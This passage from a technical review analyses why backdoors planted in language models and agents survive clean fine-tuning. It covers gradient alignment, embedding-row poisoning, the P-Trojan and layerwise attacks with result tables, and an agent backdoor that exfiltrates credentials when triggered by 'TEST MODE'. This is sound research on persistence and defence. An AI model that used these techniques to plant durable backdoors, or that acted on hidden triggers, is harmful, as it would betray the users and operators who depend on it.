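The inner product is a sum over parameters, so we can split it into the set $R$ that the clean data reach and the set $U$ that they do not:

$$g_b^{\top}g_c=\sum_{i\in R}g_{b,i}\,g_{c,i}+\sum_{i\in U}g_{b,i}\cdot 0.$$

The second sum is zero, however strongly the backdoor depends on the parameters in $U$. A missing gradient therefore prevents those parameters from weakening the backdoor, but changes to the parameters in $R$ can still destroy it. In the toy model, $e$ is in $U$ and $w$ is in $R$, and the change in $w$ is enough to destroy the backdoor.

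Real backdoors nearly always depend on some parameters in $R$. The model processes a trigger's embedding row with attention and feed-forward layers that it also uses on every clean sentence. An attacker who plants the backdoor in several early layers still relies on the later layers to turn the signal into an output.

Some evidence suggests that backdoors are lost in this way. Li and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was short, the harmful request still dominated activity in the middle layers, so later safety training on such requests overwrote the pathway the backdoor used. Short-trigger backdoors had almost no effect after one round of safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds. The success rate of Kurita and colleagues' attack fell from 100% to 65% when the victim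 raised the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, although they did not measure which weights were responsible.

The expansion assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each coordinate, which can reverse the sign of the change in backdoor loss. Suppose $g_b=(1,-2)$ and $g_c=(1,0.1)$. The inner product is 0.8, so a plain gradient step lowers the backdoor loss by $0.8\eta$. If these gradients are steady, Adam moves both coordinates by about $\eta$, and the backdoor loss rises by about $\eta$.

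### Survival in parameters that clean data use

A backdoor can persist even when clean data produces gradients on its parameters. The sum over $R$ can be zero because its terms cancel, or positive because the two gradients point in similar directions. In the toy model, the gradient of the triggered score with respect to $w$ is $c+e=(2,-4)$. Moving $w$ by $(0.2,0.1)$, at right angles to that gradient, changes both weights but leaves the triggered score at −2. Moving it by $(0.2,0.2)$ makes the backdoor stronger. Cui and colleagues rely on the same effect when they search for triggers whose gradients align with those of the clean task.

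In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed trigger to plant a backdoor in three language models that act as software-engineering agents. When a code comment contained the words "TEST MODE", the agent tried to send a file of credentials to an outside server. After 3,000 clean updates, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

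They then used the first-order expansion to identify two properties that might help a backdoor survive. The first is its initial strength, meaning a low backdoor loss before fine-tuning, and the second is how compatible its gradient is with the clean gradient. They compared variants that differed mainly in one property, and each property was associated with a higher attack success rate after fine-tuning. Further training for both properties before release raised the rates after clean fine-tuning to 21%, 74% and 37%.

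The trigger's words were the same before and after this extra training, so the gain cannot come from choosing rarer tokens. Part of the gain might still come from shifting the backdoor into less-used weights inside the network. After the clean fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on software tasks changed the rates by at most two percentage points when the trigger appeared at a random position. When the trigger appeared at the first possible position, the rate rose in two cases, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, and Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused the increases.

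### The study of orthogonality and linearity

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain persistence largely by the angle between the gradients of the backdoor and clean tasks. They studied 14 attacks on image classifiers and 12 defences. A network trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images learned the backdoor within about 10 epochs and went on learning the clean task for much longer, so they treated training as a backdoor task followed by a clean task.

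Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the network's output, $\theta_b$ the weights at the end of the backdoor task and $\theta_c$ the weights at the end of the clean task. The backdoor is orthogonal to the clean task if, for every triggered image $x_b$,

$$\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\perp(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the outputs on triggered images then stay exactly the same. Their proof treats the network as linear in its weights near $\theta_b$, so the change in output is the inner product that the definition sets to zero. The theorem more or less restates the assumption, so the important question is how well real networks satisfy that assumption.

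They also derive a bound for networks that satisfy it only roughly. Let the columns of $\Phi_c$ and $\Phi_b$ be the gradients of the output on the $n_c$ clean and $n_b$ triggered examples, and let $\tilde Y_c$ be the errors that the backdoored network makes on the clean examples before it learns the clean task. If $r_b$ and $\tilde r_b$ are the mean squared errors on triggered images before and after clean training, measured against the attacker's label, then

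$$\tilde r_b\le 2r_b+\frac{2}{n_b}\left\|(\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_c)^{-1}\right\|^2\|\tilde Y_c\|^2\,\|\Phi_c^{\top}\Phi_b\|_F^2.$$

The last factor is the sum of the squared inner products between clean and triggered gradients. Parameters that no clean input uses contribute nothing to those inner products. The factor $\|\tilde Y_c\|^2$ is small if the network already fits the clean data. The bound therefore separates two reasons why a clean gradient can be small: clean inputs don't use the parameters, or the network already fits the clean data.

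The bound has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. Its proof inverts $\Phi_c$, which requires as many clean examples as parameters, but the linear approximation is meant for networks with far more parameters than examples. The bound also applies to squared error, not to the attack success rate. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) lists work on gradient orthogonality among studies that do not bound attack success.

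To measure orthogonality, Zhang and colleagues computed the angle between two gradients for the whole network, one averaged over a batch of 1,024 clean images and the other over a batch of triggered images. They counted an angle of about 70° (a cosine similarity of 0.34) as orthogonal. This measurement compares two gradients at one point in training, while the definition compares a gradient with the total change in the network's parameters during clean training.

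Linearity describes how simply the network maps the trigger to its output. The researchers selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on poisoned images, added noise to the inputs of this sub-network, and measured how well a linear regression predicted the changes in its outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. They argue that a trigger produces large activations, in a range where the ReLU is linear, so a single hyperplane can separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

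In an experiment close to clean fine-tuning, they trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The network still had much to learn from the clean images, so the backdoor's survival cannot be explained by the network having already fitted them. But the angle of about 72° does not show whether the backdoor's parameters received gradient from the clean data. Two gradients are orthogonal if they fall on different parameters, but also if they fall on the same parameters and their products sum to zero, and a single angle for the whole network cannot distinguish these cases.

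The defence results are more informative here. Fine-pruning removes the units that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the network on clean data. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the network to match the internal attention patterns of a cleaner teacher model. These are the results for seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Attack and trigger | Angle | Linearity | Success before defence | After fine-pruning | After NAD |
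|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 78.8° | 0.99 | 100% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Lira, learned faint noise | 72.8° | 1.00 | 100% | 60.4% | 100% |
| SIG, a fence-like pattern | 72.2° | 0.77 | 99.7% | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 65.4° | 0.82 | 99.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Instagram, a photo filter | 62.4° | 0.82 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Reflection, a blended reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
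| Composite, ordinary features combined | 43.0° | 0.68 | 94.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to overlap between the neurons used by the backdoor and those used by the clean task. Pruning and unlearning work if these neurons are different, but the composite attack's trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, so it may have no separate neurons to remove. Low linearity weakens other defences, which rely on a clean separation between triggered and normal inputs or on traces in the weights. A classifier trained to recognise backdoored networks from their weights separated patch-trigger models from clean ones perfectly, but scored only 0.62 for WaNet, where 0.5 is chance.

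The composite and reflection backdoors survived both pruning of the least active units and further clean training. Unless the pruning missed the units that mattered, these backdoors depend on units that clean images use regularly. This is fairly good evidence that a backdoor can persist without gradient starvation.

The angle is a poor predictor in individual cases, though. Lira scored high on both measures and still survived, while WaNet and Instagram scored lower and did not survive. On a dataset of traffic signs, the outcomes for Lira and Instagram were reversed, with fine-pruning reducing Lira's attack success rate to 0.25% and leaving Instagram's at 78%. Zhang and colleagues also modified the patch attack so that it affected only one class of image. For three pairs of classes, the angles were between 47° and 50°, but the attack success rates after fine-pruning were 7%, 50% and 9%.

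The bound also seems to give the wrong prediction for the composite attack. It allows a large backdoor error when the gradients overlap strongly, and Zhang and colleagues infer that clean training then mitigates the backdoor. But the composite attack had the greatest overlap and was among the hardest to remove. This is probably because the bound squares the inner products, which discards their sign. An angle of 43° means a cosine of +0.73, and by Kurita and colleagues' expansion a clean step in that direction lowers the backdoor loss. Overlap can therefore help a backdoor survive both by making its neurons hard to isolate and by letting clean training reinforce it.

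### From one step to thousands

First-order reasoning is reliable only for small changes to the weights. A more careful version includes the curvature of the backdoor loss. If $\kappa$ is the largest curvature along the step and $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, one clean step changes $L_b$ by at most

$$-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\varphi+\tfrac12\eta^2\kappa\,\|g_c\|^2.$$

*BadCLIP++* (2026) studies models that learn from images and text together. It uses a bound based on angle and curvature to argue that clean fine-tuning preserves a backdoor if the gradients align and the learning rate is small. The argument applies to a single fine-tuning step within a region where the backdoor loss is already low.

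A fine-tuning run may have thousands of steps, and both gradients change along the way, so applying the expansion to a whole run requires recomputing the inner product at every step. Using only the starting gradients is much less accurate. If $T$ steps all point in roughly the same direction, the curvature error grows with $(\eta T)^2$ instead of $\eta^2T$, which makes it 6,300 times larger for a run of 6,300 steps.

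An estimate based on the starting gradients can even predict the wrong outcome. Suppose the toy model uses the usual logistic loss, so the backdoor loss is $\log(1+e^s)$ for a triggered score $s$. At $s=-2$, the loss is 0.13 and its slope is 0.12. Fine-tuning to $w=(1.2,0.4)$ raises $s$ by 2.8, so the first-order estimate of the new loss is $0.13+0.12\times2.8\approx0.46$. The backdoor works when the loss is below 0.69, so this estimate predicts that it survives. The actual loss is 1.17, and the backdoor is gone. The stronger the backdoor is at the start, the smaller its gradient, and the less the first step shows about whether the backdoor will survive fine-tuning.

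The sets $R$ and $U$ also change, for example when a dormant unit becomes active or a later batch contains the trigger token. Zhan and colleagues saw the attack success rate go up and down during 3,000 clean updates, which a single inner product computed at the start cannot predict.

### Backdoors that return

A backdoor can still be stored in the model when its attack success rate is low after fine-tuning. In the toy model with $w=(1.2,0.4)$, the trigger vector $e$ is intact. If later training raises the second weight above 0.6, the triggered score becomes negative again and the backdoor works again, without any new poisoned data.

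Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested for something similar in image models that three defences had apparently repaired. Using a test proposed by Min and colleagues, they fine-tuned the repaired models for a few epochs on data that included a small number of poisoned examples. The attack success rate rose above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same fine-tuning. The defences had changed the outputs but left enough of the backdoor in the weights for the models to relearn it quickly. The test doesn't identify which weights held it.

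Zhu and colleagues use a stricter definition of complete removal, under which the repaired model must give the same outputs as a model that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. They conclude that in a network that is linear in its weights, training on the repair data must change the weights in a direction directly opposite to the change that planted the backdoor and orthogonal to what the network learned from the clean task. Clean fine-tuning cannot do this if the clean and backdoor gradients are orthogonal, because its steps then have no component along the backdoor's direction.

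## Experiments with rare-token triggers

Two studies from 2020 and 2021 tested how often a backdoor with a rare trigger word survives clean fine-tuning. In both, the attacker planted the backdoor in BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the victim then fine-tuned it as a text classifier. The studies are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful because, in a classifier, a token that is absent from the fine-tuning data gets no gradient on its embedding row.

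### Trigger rows made from positive words

Kurita and colleagues wanted their backdoor to survive a victim's training on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. They used five triggers, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", all rare in a large corpus of books. At test time they inserted one trigger into each sentence of about 11 words.

The attack begins with embedding surgery, in which the attacker picks ten words that indicate the target class, such as "great", "excellent" and "wonderful", averages their embeddings, and replaces the trigger's embedding with the average. The attacker then trains the whole model on poisoned data, with a penalty that applies when the clean and backdoor gradients have a negative inner product.

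The victim then fine-tuned every weight with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 32. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 100%. Ordinary data poisoning with the same triggers also reached 100% when the attacker had the SST-2 data, so this setting doesn't show what the surgery or the penalty adds. An attacker with that data had also trained the model on the victim's own examples, so the errors on clean data may have been small from the start of fine-tuning, which would have made all the clean gradients small too.

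A harsher setting separates the methods better. These are the success rates on SST-2 after clean fine-tuning at $5\times10^{-5}$ in batches of 8, for an attacker with the SST-2 data and for one who had only IMDb, a set of longer film reviews:

| What the attacker did | Attacker had SST-2 | Attacker had only IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary data poisoning | 39.5% | 10.3% |
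| Poisoning with the gradient penalty | 50.5% | 29.6% |
| Embedding surgery alone | 38.6% | 30.1% |
| Surgery and ordinary poisoning | 50.7% | 29.0% |
| Surgery, then poisoning with the penalty | 63.1% | 52.8% |
| Poisoning with the penalty, then surgery | 34.9% | 25.7% |

Most of the damage to the backdoor comes from the learning rate. When Kurita and colleagues raised only the learning rate, the success rate of the full attack fell from 100% to 65%, but when they reduced only the batch size, it was still 99.7%. The smaller batches quadruple the number of steps, so the learning rates summed over all steps are higher in that run than in the run with the raised rate. Large steps therefore seem to harm the backdoor more than many small ones. The researchers suggest that a victim could defend against the attack by using a learning rate just below the point where training diverges, although clean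 accuracy also fell by about two points.

The fall to 65% probably came from changes elsewhere in the network, not in the triggers' embedding rows. If none of the five strings occurs in the SST-2 training sentences, Adam without weight decay would have left those rows as the attacker wrote them.

Embedding surgery alone comes closest to testing the embedding rows in isolation. The attacker changes five rows and apparently leaves the rest of BERT as published, and the victim then trains the classifier. The trigger still flipped 38.6% of negative sentences. Surgery alone also depended less on the attacker's data than ordinary poisoning did. When the attacker used IMDb, Yelp or Amazon reviews instead of SST-2, surgery alone had a success rate of 30% to 33%, while ordinary poisoning dropped to between 10% and 26%.

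The last row of the table shows that writing the averaged vector into the embedding rows after the penalised training lowered the success rate from 50.5% to 34.9%, slightly below the rate for surgery alone. So the attacker's changes to the other weights added nothing once the rows they had been trained with were overwritten. The backdoor seems to have relied on a match between particular rows and the layers that use them.

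The victim's clean data probably help the averaged vector keep working after the victim has retrained the layers above it. The vector resembles those of ten positive words, and training on sentiment teaches the network to treat such vectors as positive. The trigger's row stays in place because it receives no gradient, and clean updates to the other weights preserve its effect. If this explanation is right, surgery works best against a victim whose task is close to the attacker's.

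The pattern was similar on other tasks and models. For detecting offensive tweets, in the harsher setting, the full attack kept a success rate of 100%, against 56.7% for ordinary poisoning. With XLNet, another language model, ordinary poisoning (13.6%) and penalised poisoning (15.1%) ended close to the clean model's 12.9%, while the full attack still succeeded 40.2% of the time. The full attack was less effective on spam, flipping only 57.8% of spam emails even in the milder setting. Kurita and colleagues attribute this to the strong signals of spam in the rest of the text.

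### One optimised row

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, stored the whole backdoor in one embedding row. They took a working BERT classifier, froze everything except the trigger's row, and adjusted that row by gradient descent until triggered text received the target label. They kept the row's norm unchanged so it would not stand out.

Because only one row changed, the backdoored model gives exactly the same output as the original on text without the trigger. Accuracy on SST-2 was 92.55% with and without the backdoor. It fell from 93.58% to 93.57% on IMDb and from 97.03% to 97.00% on 400,000 Amazon reviews. These small losses presumably come from test reviews that happen to contain the trigger word, a handful on IMDb and around 120 on Amazon.

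A "rare" trigger can therefore appear in clean data, and its embedding row then gets an ordinary gradient. The effect should be small here. If five IMDb training reviews each contained the word once, it would occur 15 times over three epochs. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the earlier bound for Adam implies that each coordinate of the row would move by less than 0.01.

To test persistence, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the attacked models on clean data for three epochs and kept the version with the best clean validation accuracy. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

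| Data for planting → data for clean fine-tuning | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | Kurita and colleagues' full attack | One optimised row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 7.24% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 7.24% | 94.16% | 99.53% | 100% |
| IMDb → IMDb | 8.65% | 98.59% | 98.11% | 98.84% |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 8.65% | 34.60% | 98.21% | 98.33% |

In three of the four cases, backdoors from ordinary poisoning of all the weights survived almost as well as those planted in a single row. The two methods differed clearly only in the move from SST-2 to IMDb, where the optimised row kept a success rate of 98.33%. A backdoor planted in one row can therefore survive while clean training changes every layer that uses that row.

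The 34.60% for ordinary poisoning is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suspect that text length is responsible. SST-2 training sentences average 10 words and IMDb reviews about 230, and they inserted one trigger per 100 words, so a backdoor learned on short sentences has to outweigh far more text on IMDb. But another of their experiments suggests that length isn't the only cause. When they poisoned a finished IMDb classifier with SST-2 sentences and tested it without further fine-tuning, ordinary poisoning succeeded 98.59% of the time on the long reviews, compared with 95.86% for the single row. The two experiments used different starting models, so they aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, but much of the gap probably arose during clean fine-tuning.

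### Why the two embedding-only results differ

Averaged rows had a success rate of 38.6% on SST-2, against 100% for an optimised row. Yang and colleagues searched for a vector that overrides the rest of the text, whereas an average of positive words may have little more influence than one extra positive word. Even an unattacked classifier would often still label a scathing sentence negative after "wonderful" was inserted. Some of the 61-point gap may therefore be unrelated to fine-tuning. Surgery alone can't be tested before fine-tuning to provide a baseline, because BERT isn't yet a sentiment classifier at that stage.

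The victims also trained differently. Kurita and colleagues tested surgery alone only in the harsher setting, where even their full attack fell to 63.1%. For their clean models, Yang and colleagues used batches of 32 and chose learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$ for SST-2 and $2\times10^{-5}$ for IMDb, but they give no separate rates for the victim. If the victim used the same values, the layers around the optimised row were trained much more gently than in Kurita and colleagues' test.

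The starting point also matters, because an attacker can optimise a row only against a classifier that already works, so later training on the same task has less to change. This applies most strongly to the SST-2 → SST-2 result, where the model had already fitted the victim's data. Text length cannot explain the optimised row's advantage, because its triggers were sparser in the IMDb tests, at one per 100 words, than the averaged rows' triggers, at one in about 11.

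Surgery alone therefore tests whether a plausible vector in an unused row gains an effect from the victim's own training, while the single-row attack tests if an optimised vector keeps the effect it already had. Neither isolates the role of the missing gradient. An experimenter could do that by planting the same optimised vector in two copies of a model and fine-tuning both on clean data, with the trigger word included, under correct labels, for only one copy. The difference in persistence would show what the gradient on that row contributes, apart from changes in the other layers. Comparing against a common word's row would be less exact, because changing that row would also damage the model's ordinary behaviour.

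### Triggers chosen for gradient alignment

Rare triggers have fared worse in tests on more recent models. In December 2025, Cui and colleagues published an alignment-based attack called P-Trojan, which they tested on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They poisoned about 40% of the training examples to make each model refuse to answer when an SST-2 prompt ended in the trigger. The victim then fine-tuned the model for three epochs on clean SST-2 examples, which is a severe test because it uses the same task the attacker targeted.

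The comparison included ordinary poisoning with a fixed sequence of rare tokens, and a variant whose tokens the attacker chose to make the backdoor loss as low as possible. A further method, BadEdit, edits the weights of selected feed-forward layers directly. The table gives attack success rates before and after the clean SST-2 training:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
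| Ordinary poisoning, rare tokens | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Tokens chosen for low backdoor loss | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct weight editing | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Tokens chosen for gradient alignment | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The ordinary triggers were chosen to be rare, but two of the three backdoors still almost disappeared, so a rare trigger is not enough to protect a backdoor.

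Gradient alignment is a reasonable explanation for the 100s in the last row, but the evidence for it is limited. The cosine similarities of 0.20 (ordinary trigger) and 0.60 (aligned trigger) come from a single comparison, whose success rates match those of the smallest model. Cui and colleagues don't report cosine similarities for the two models in which the ordinary backdoor nearly vanished. Trigger length also changed with the model, from 3 tokens in the smallest to 10 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 15 in Llama, so the table can't show how persistence depends on model size.

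Some backdoors may also survive better because they start out stronger. The ordinary backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B worked less than half the time even before clean training. Even when two attacks both start at a 100% success rate, one may have a much lower backdoor loss and so be able to weaken more before its success rate falls. The variant with a low backdoor loss partly controls for this. It survived better than ordinary poisoning on all three models, but its success rate still fell to 4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that alignment helps backdoors survive beyond the effect of initial strength.

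The paper gives no baseline for the weight-editing figures, and they need one. Cui and colleagues kept that method's original set-up instead of using the refusal as its target. If the target was one of the two sentiment labels and the success rate counted all sentences, a model with no backdoor would score about 50%. The apparently perfect persistence of weight editing could then be very weak evidence that the backdoor survived fine-tuning.

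The victim next trained on school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. The success rate of the aligned triggers stayed at 99% or 100%, while that of the triggers chosen for low loss ended between 15% and 29%. For the two larger models, this stage also included 2,000 clean SST-2 examples, a practice called replay that helps a model retain an earlier task. Without replay, the success rate of the aligned backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences was 80.8% instead of 87.8%.

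The effect of replay is hard to explain by a missing gradient. The replayed sentences contained no trigger, so they could not have trained the backdoor directly, yet the success rate was 33 points higher with them. The simplest explanation is that the backdoor shared parameters with the sentiment task and clean sentiment data preserved both. This fits the alignment account, although replay may also have kept the network closer to its released state overall. Freezing part of the network also kept the success rate at 100%, but it reduced accuracy on the programming tasks to 9.8%.

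The result doesn't seem to depend much on the order or choice of tasks. When the victim trained first on mathematics and programming and then on sentiment, the success rate was 99% after the first stage and 98% after the second. The success rate of a backdoor planted in the mathematics task also stayed at 100%.

### The bound behind P-Trojan

Cui and colleagues support the attack with an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. Let $D$ be the largest distance that the parameters can move, $G$ an upper limit on the size of the gradients at the final layer, and $\varphi$ the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients there. With positive constants $\beta$ and $\upsilon$, the bound is

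$$L_b(\theta+\delta\theta)\le L_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}D^2-\upsilon D G\cos\varphi.$$

A smaller angle lowers the right-hand side, so alignment should protect the backdoor. The loss is guaranteed not to rise only if the last term also outweighs the quadratic one, which requires $D\le 2\upsilon G\cos\varphi/\beta$. Long fine-tuning runs may well exceed that distance.

The proof explicitly assumes that both losses are Lipschitz continuous (they change at a limited rate), that the gradients are bounded, that the clean loss does not rise, and that the model uses linear or softmax activations. The last assumption does not hold for the models in the experiments. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), for example, lists SiLU as the activation function of Llama 3.2-1B in a configuration table. The proof also treats all of fine-tuning as one step along the clean gradient,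 and its quadratic term requires the gradient, not just the loss, to change at a limited rate.

The bound also uses $G$, an upper limit on the gradients, where the benefit of alignment depends on their actual size. Because this term is subtracted, the right-hand side is too small whenever $\cos\varphi$ is positive. A valid upper bound would need a lower limit on the gradients, and a strong backdoor's own gradient is very small.

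The most important gap for the question of location is the step from the final layer to the parameters. Write $G_b$ and $G_c$ for the backdoor and clean gradients at the final layer's outputs, and $J_b$ and $J_c$ for the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters on triggered and clean inputs. The inner product that governs a clean step is

$$g_b^{\top}g_c=G_b^{\top}J_bJ_c^{\top}G_c.$$

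The proof in effect replaces $J_bJ_c^{\top}$ with a positive constant. But $J_b$ and $J_c$ come from different inputs, so aligned gradients at the final layer don't guarantee aligned gradients on the weights. In an untied model, the part of $J_c$ for the input embedding row of a token absent from the clean data is zero, so that row contributes nothing to the inner product, however well the final-layer gradients align.

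### What the rare-token comparison leaves open

The collapse of ordinary poisoning in two of the three models doesn't directly test the missing-gradient explanation, because the attacker trained all the parameters and most of the backdoor may have been in layers that every clean sentence uses. The experiment shows that rare triggers don't protect a backdoor spread across the network, but it leaves open whether clean fine-tuning would remove one confined to an embedding row, as in Yang and colleagues' attack.

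Cui and colleagues write that they align gradients on "token embeddings", but their formula uses the final transformer layer's output for each token in the prompt, not rows of the input embedding table. These outputs change with the surrounding text, and clean prompts produce them too. The pseudocode instead takes gradients with respect to all the model's parameters. Neither version of the alignment score measures whether the trigger's rows in the input table receive a gradient.

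All three models tie their input and output tables (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024; for Llama 3.2-1B, *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*), so the trigger's rows still get the softmax background gradient from clean data.

Cui and colleagues do not report how far this moved the rows, so their results can't settle whether tying contributed to the losses. The training loss covers only the response, which on SST-2 is about one word. Once the model has learned the task, it gives nearly all the probability at that position to "positive" and "negative", so the background gradient on the trigger tokens may be too small for even Adam to enlarge. The longer answers in the mathematics and programming data would apply this gradient at more positions.

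### Tests on larger models

In 2026, Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to a software-engineering agent with 7 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 52% with the optimised trigger and 40% with the fixed one. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so if the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The 12-point gap is therefore weak evidence that optimising the trigger helps. The optimised trigger's success rate is also far below the perfect persistence on the smaller models, but model size may not be the reason, because the task, the trigger and the amount of clean training also differ.

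Initial strength made a much larger difference in the same researchers' experiments. With the trigger unchanged and gradient compatibility roughly constant, success rates after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. This makes it more of a concern that the P-Trojan comparison did not measure strength, since the optimised trigger may have survived partly because the model had learned it more firmly.

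Zhan and colleagues also kept training a model on clean data after the success rate of its ordinary backdoor had fallen to 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the rate only to 17%. They then continued from that point in two separate runs. The rate was 16% after 800 more updates on the same data, and 2% after 3,100 updates on new data. This could be because the model had largely fitted the old data, leaving its clean gradients small across all parameters. But the new data consisted of failed attempts at software tasks rather than successful ones, and that run was longer, so the larger drop may not be due to the data being new.

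EmbedX, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, is the closest recent counterpart to the single-row attack on the embedding table. The attacker optimises a continuous vector as the trigger, then maps rare words, spelling variants and equivalents in other languages to it, so that any of them activates the backdoor. According to the survey, the success rate stays high after later fine-tuning. Some of those words may well occur in a victim's data, which would give their rows a gradient, but a defender who overwrote one row would still leave the others in place.

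Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested triggers that are not rare tokens, including place names, languages and a formal writing style. They planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the agents to install a second backdoor, which erased about 56% of the original ones. Because this was not clean fine-tuning, the figure is weak evidence of what clean data alone would do. In some cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The model could still recognise the trigger and had lost only the link to the original response. The same can happen when a trigger's embedding row survives but the layers that process it have changed.

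## Experiments with early and frozen layers

A victim who fine-tunes a pretrained network usually attaches a new output layer with random weights. The errors are large at first, and the layers closest to the output can reduce them most directly. Early layers compute more general features, such as edges and patches of colour in an image, which the new task can often use as they are. Clean gradients are then unlikely to push the early weights consistently in one direction. Under Adam, how far a weight moves depends more on this consistency than on the size of the gradients. This is the usual explanation for why early layers end up closer to their released values than later ones.

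An early layer whose weights change little during fine-tuning can still change more at a higher learning rate or on a task that needs different features. Freezing the layer keeps its weights fixed, so if a backdoor stored there stops working, the cause must be elsewhere in the network.

### A poisoning loss at every layer

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, argued that ordinary poisoning mostly changes a model's later layers because the attacker computes the loss from the last layer's output. The victim's fine-tuning also mostly changes those layers, so the backdoor is where it is easiest to overwrite. They therefore added a loss at every layer of BERT.

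BERT places a special token at the start of each text, and the classifier reads that token's vector as a summary of the whole. Let $h_i(x)$ be the summary vector after layer $i$, and $F$ a single linear classifier that all layers share. With $y$ as the correct label, $x^*$ as the text with the trigger and $y^*$ as the attacker's label, the loss is

$$L=\sum_i\Bigl[\ell\bigl(F(h_i(x)),y\bigr)+\ell\bigl(F(h_i(x^*)),y^*\bigr)\Bigr].$$

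The paper's formula swaps the clean and triggered vectors, evidently by mistake. The term for layer 2 depends only on the embeddings and the first two layers, so those layers have to learn to respond to the trigger themselves. Each layer of BERT adds its result to its input, so an early change that favours the attacker's label can reach the output unless a later layer cancels it.

The researchers inserted one rare string, such as "cf", at a random place in each text. The victim then fine-tuned the model on clean data for three epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

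| Data for planting → data for clean fine-tuning | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | Poisoning with the gradient penalty | Loss at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDb → IMDb | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |

All three attacks used the same kind of rare string as a trigger, so clean data should leave the triggers' embedding rows equally untouched. The attacks differ in how they trained the rest of the network, which receives gradient from every clean sentence, so the layerwise attack's advantage more likely comes from that difference.

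The learning rate in this test was higher than the usual range for BERT, which is about $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. At $2\times10^{-5}$ all three backdoors still worked. The two older attacks began to weaken at $5\times10^{-5}$, and their success rates fell below 50% by $7\times10^{-5}$, consistent with Kurita and colleagues' finding that large steps damage backdoors most. The comparison also omits embedding surgery, so the gradient-penalty column covers only part of Kurita and colleagues' attack. The layerwise attack lowered clean accuracy from the clean model's 92.5% to 89.5% on SST-2, and from 93.5% to 88.6% on IMDb.

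The attack largely failed when the attacker used SST-2 and the victim used IMDb, where its 15.0% rate was only about six points above the clean model's. Text length explains part of this, because the test inserted only one trigger into each long IMDb review. With ten triggers per review, the rate rose to 55.7%, and even the rate for ordinary poisoning rose from 11.0% to 37.0%. A good part of both backdoors had therefore survived fine-tuning, but was too weak for one trigger to change the prediction on a long review. Li, Song and colleagues don't report rates for a clean model with ten triggers or for these backdoors before fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much the fine-tuning removed.

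Results on spam were less consistent. When attacker and victim both used the Lingspam dataset, the layerwise attack reached 81.2% and ordinary poisoning 82.1%. When the attacker had only Enron emails and the victim fine-tuned on Lingspam, the layerwise attack reached 79.2% and ordinary poisoning 44.2%. When the attacker had only Lingspam emails and the victim fine-tuned on Enron, all three attacks ended below 3%. In that last setting, a two-word trigger with the same layerwise loss reached 32.2%. The researchers had introduced this trigger mainly to make scanning harder, but they suggest that learning the connection between two words leaves a trace that fine-tuning does not easily erase.

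### Where the trigger's effect fades

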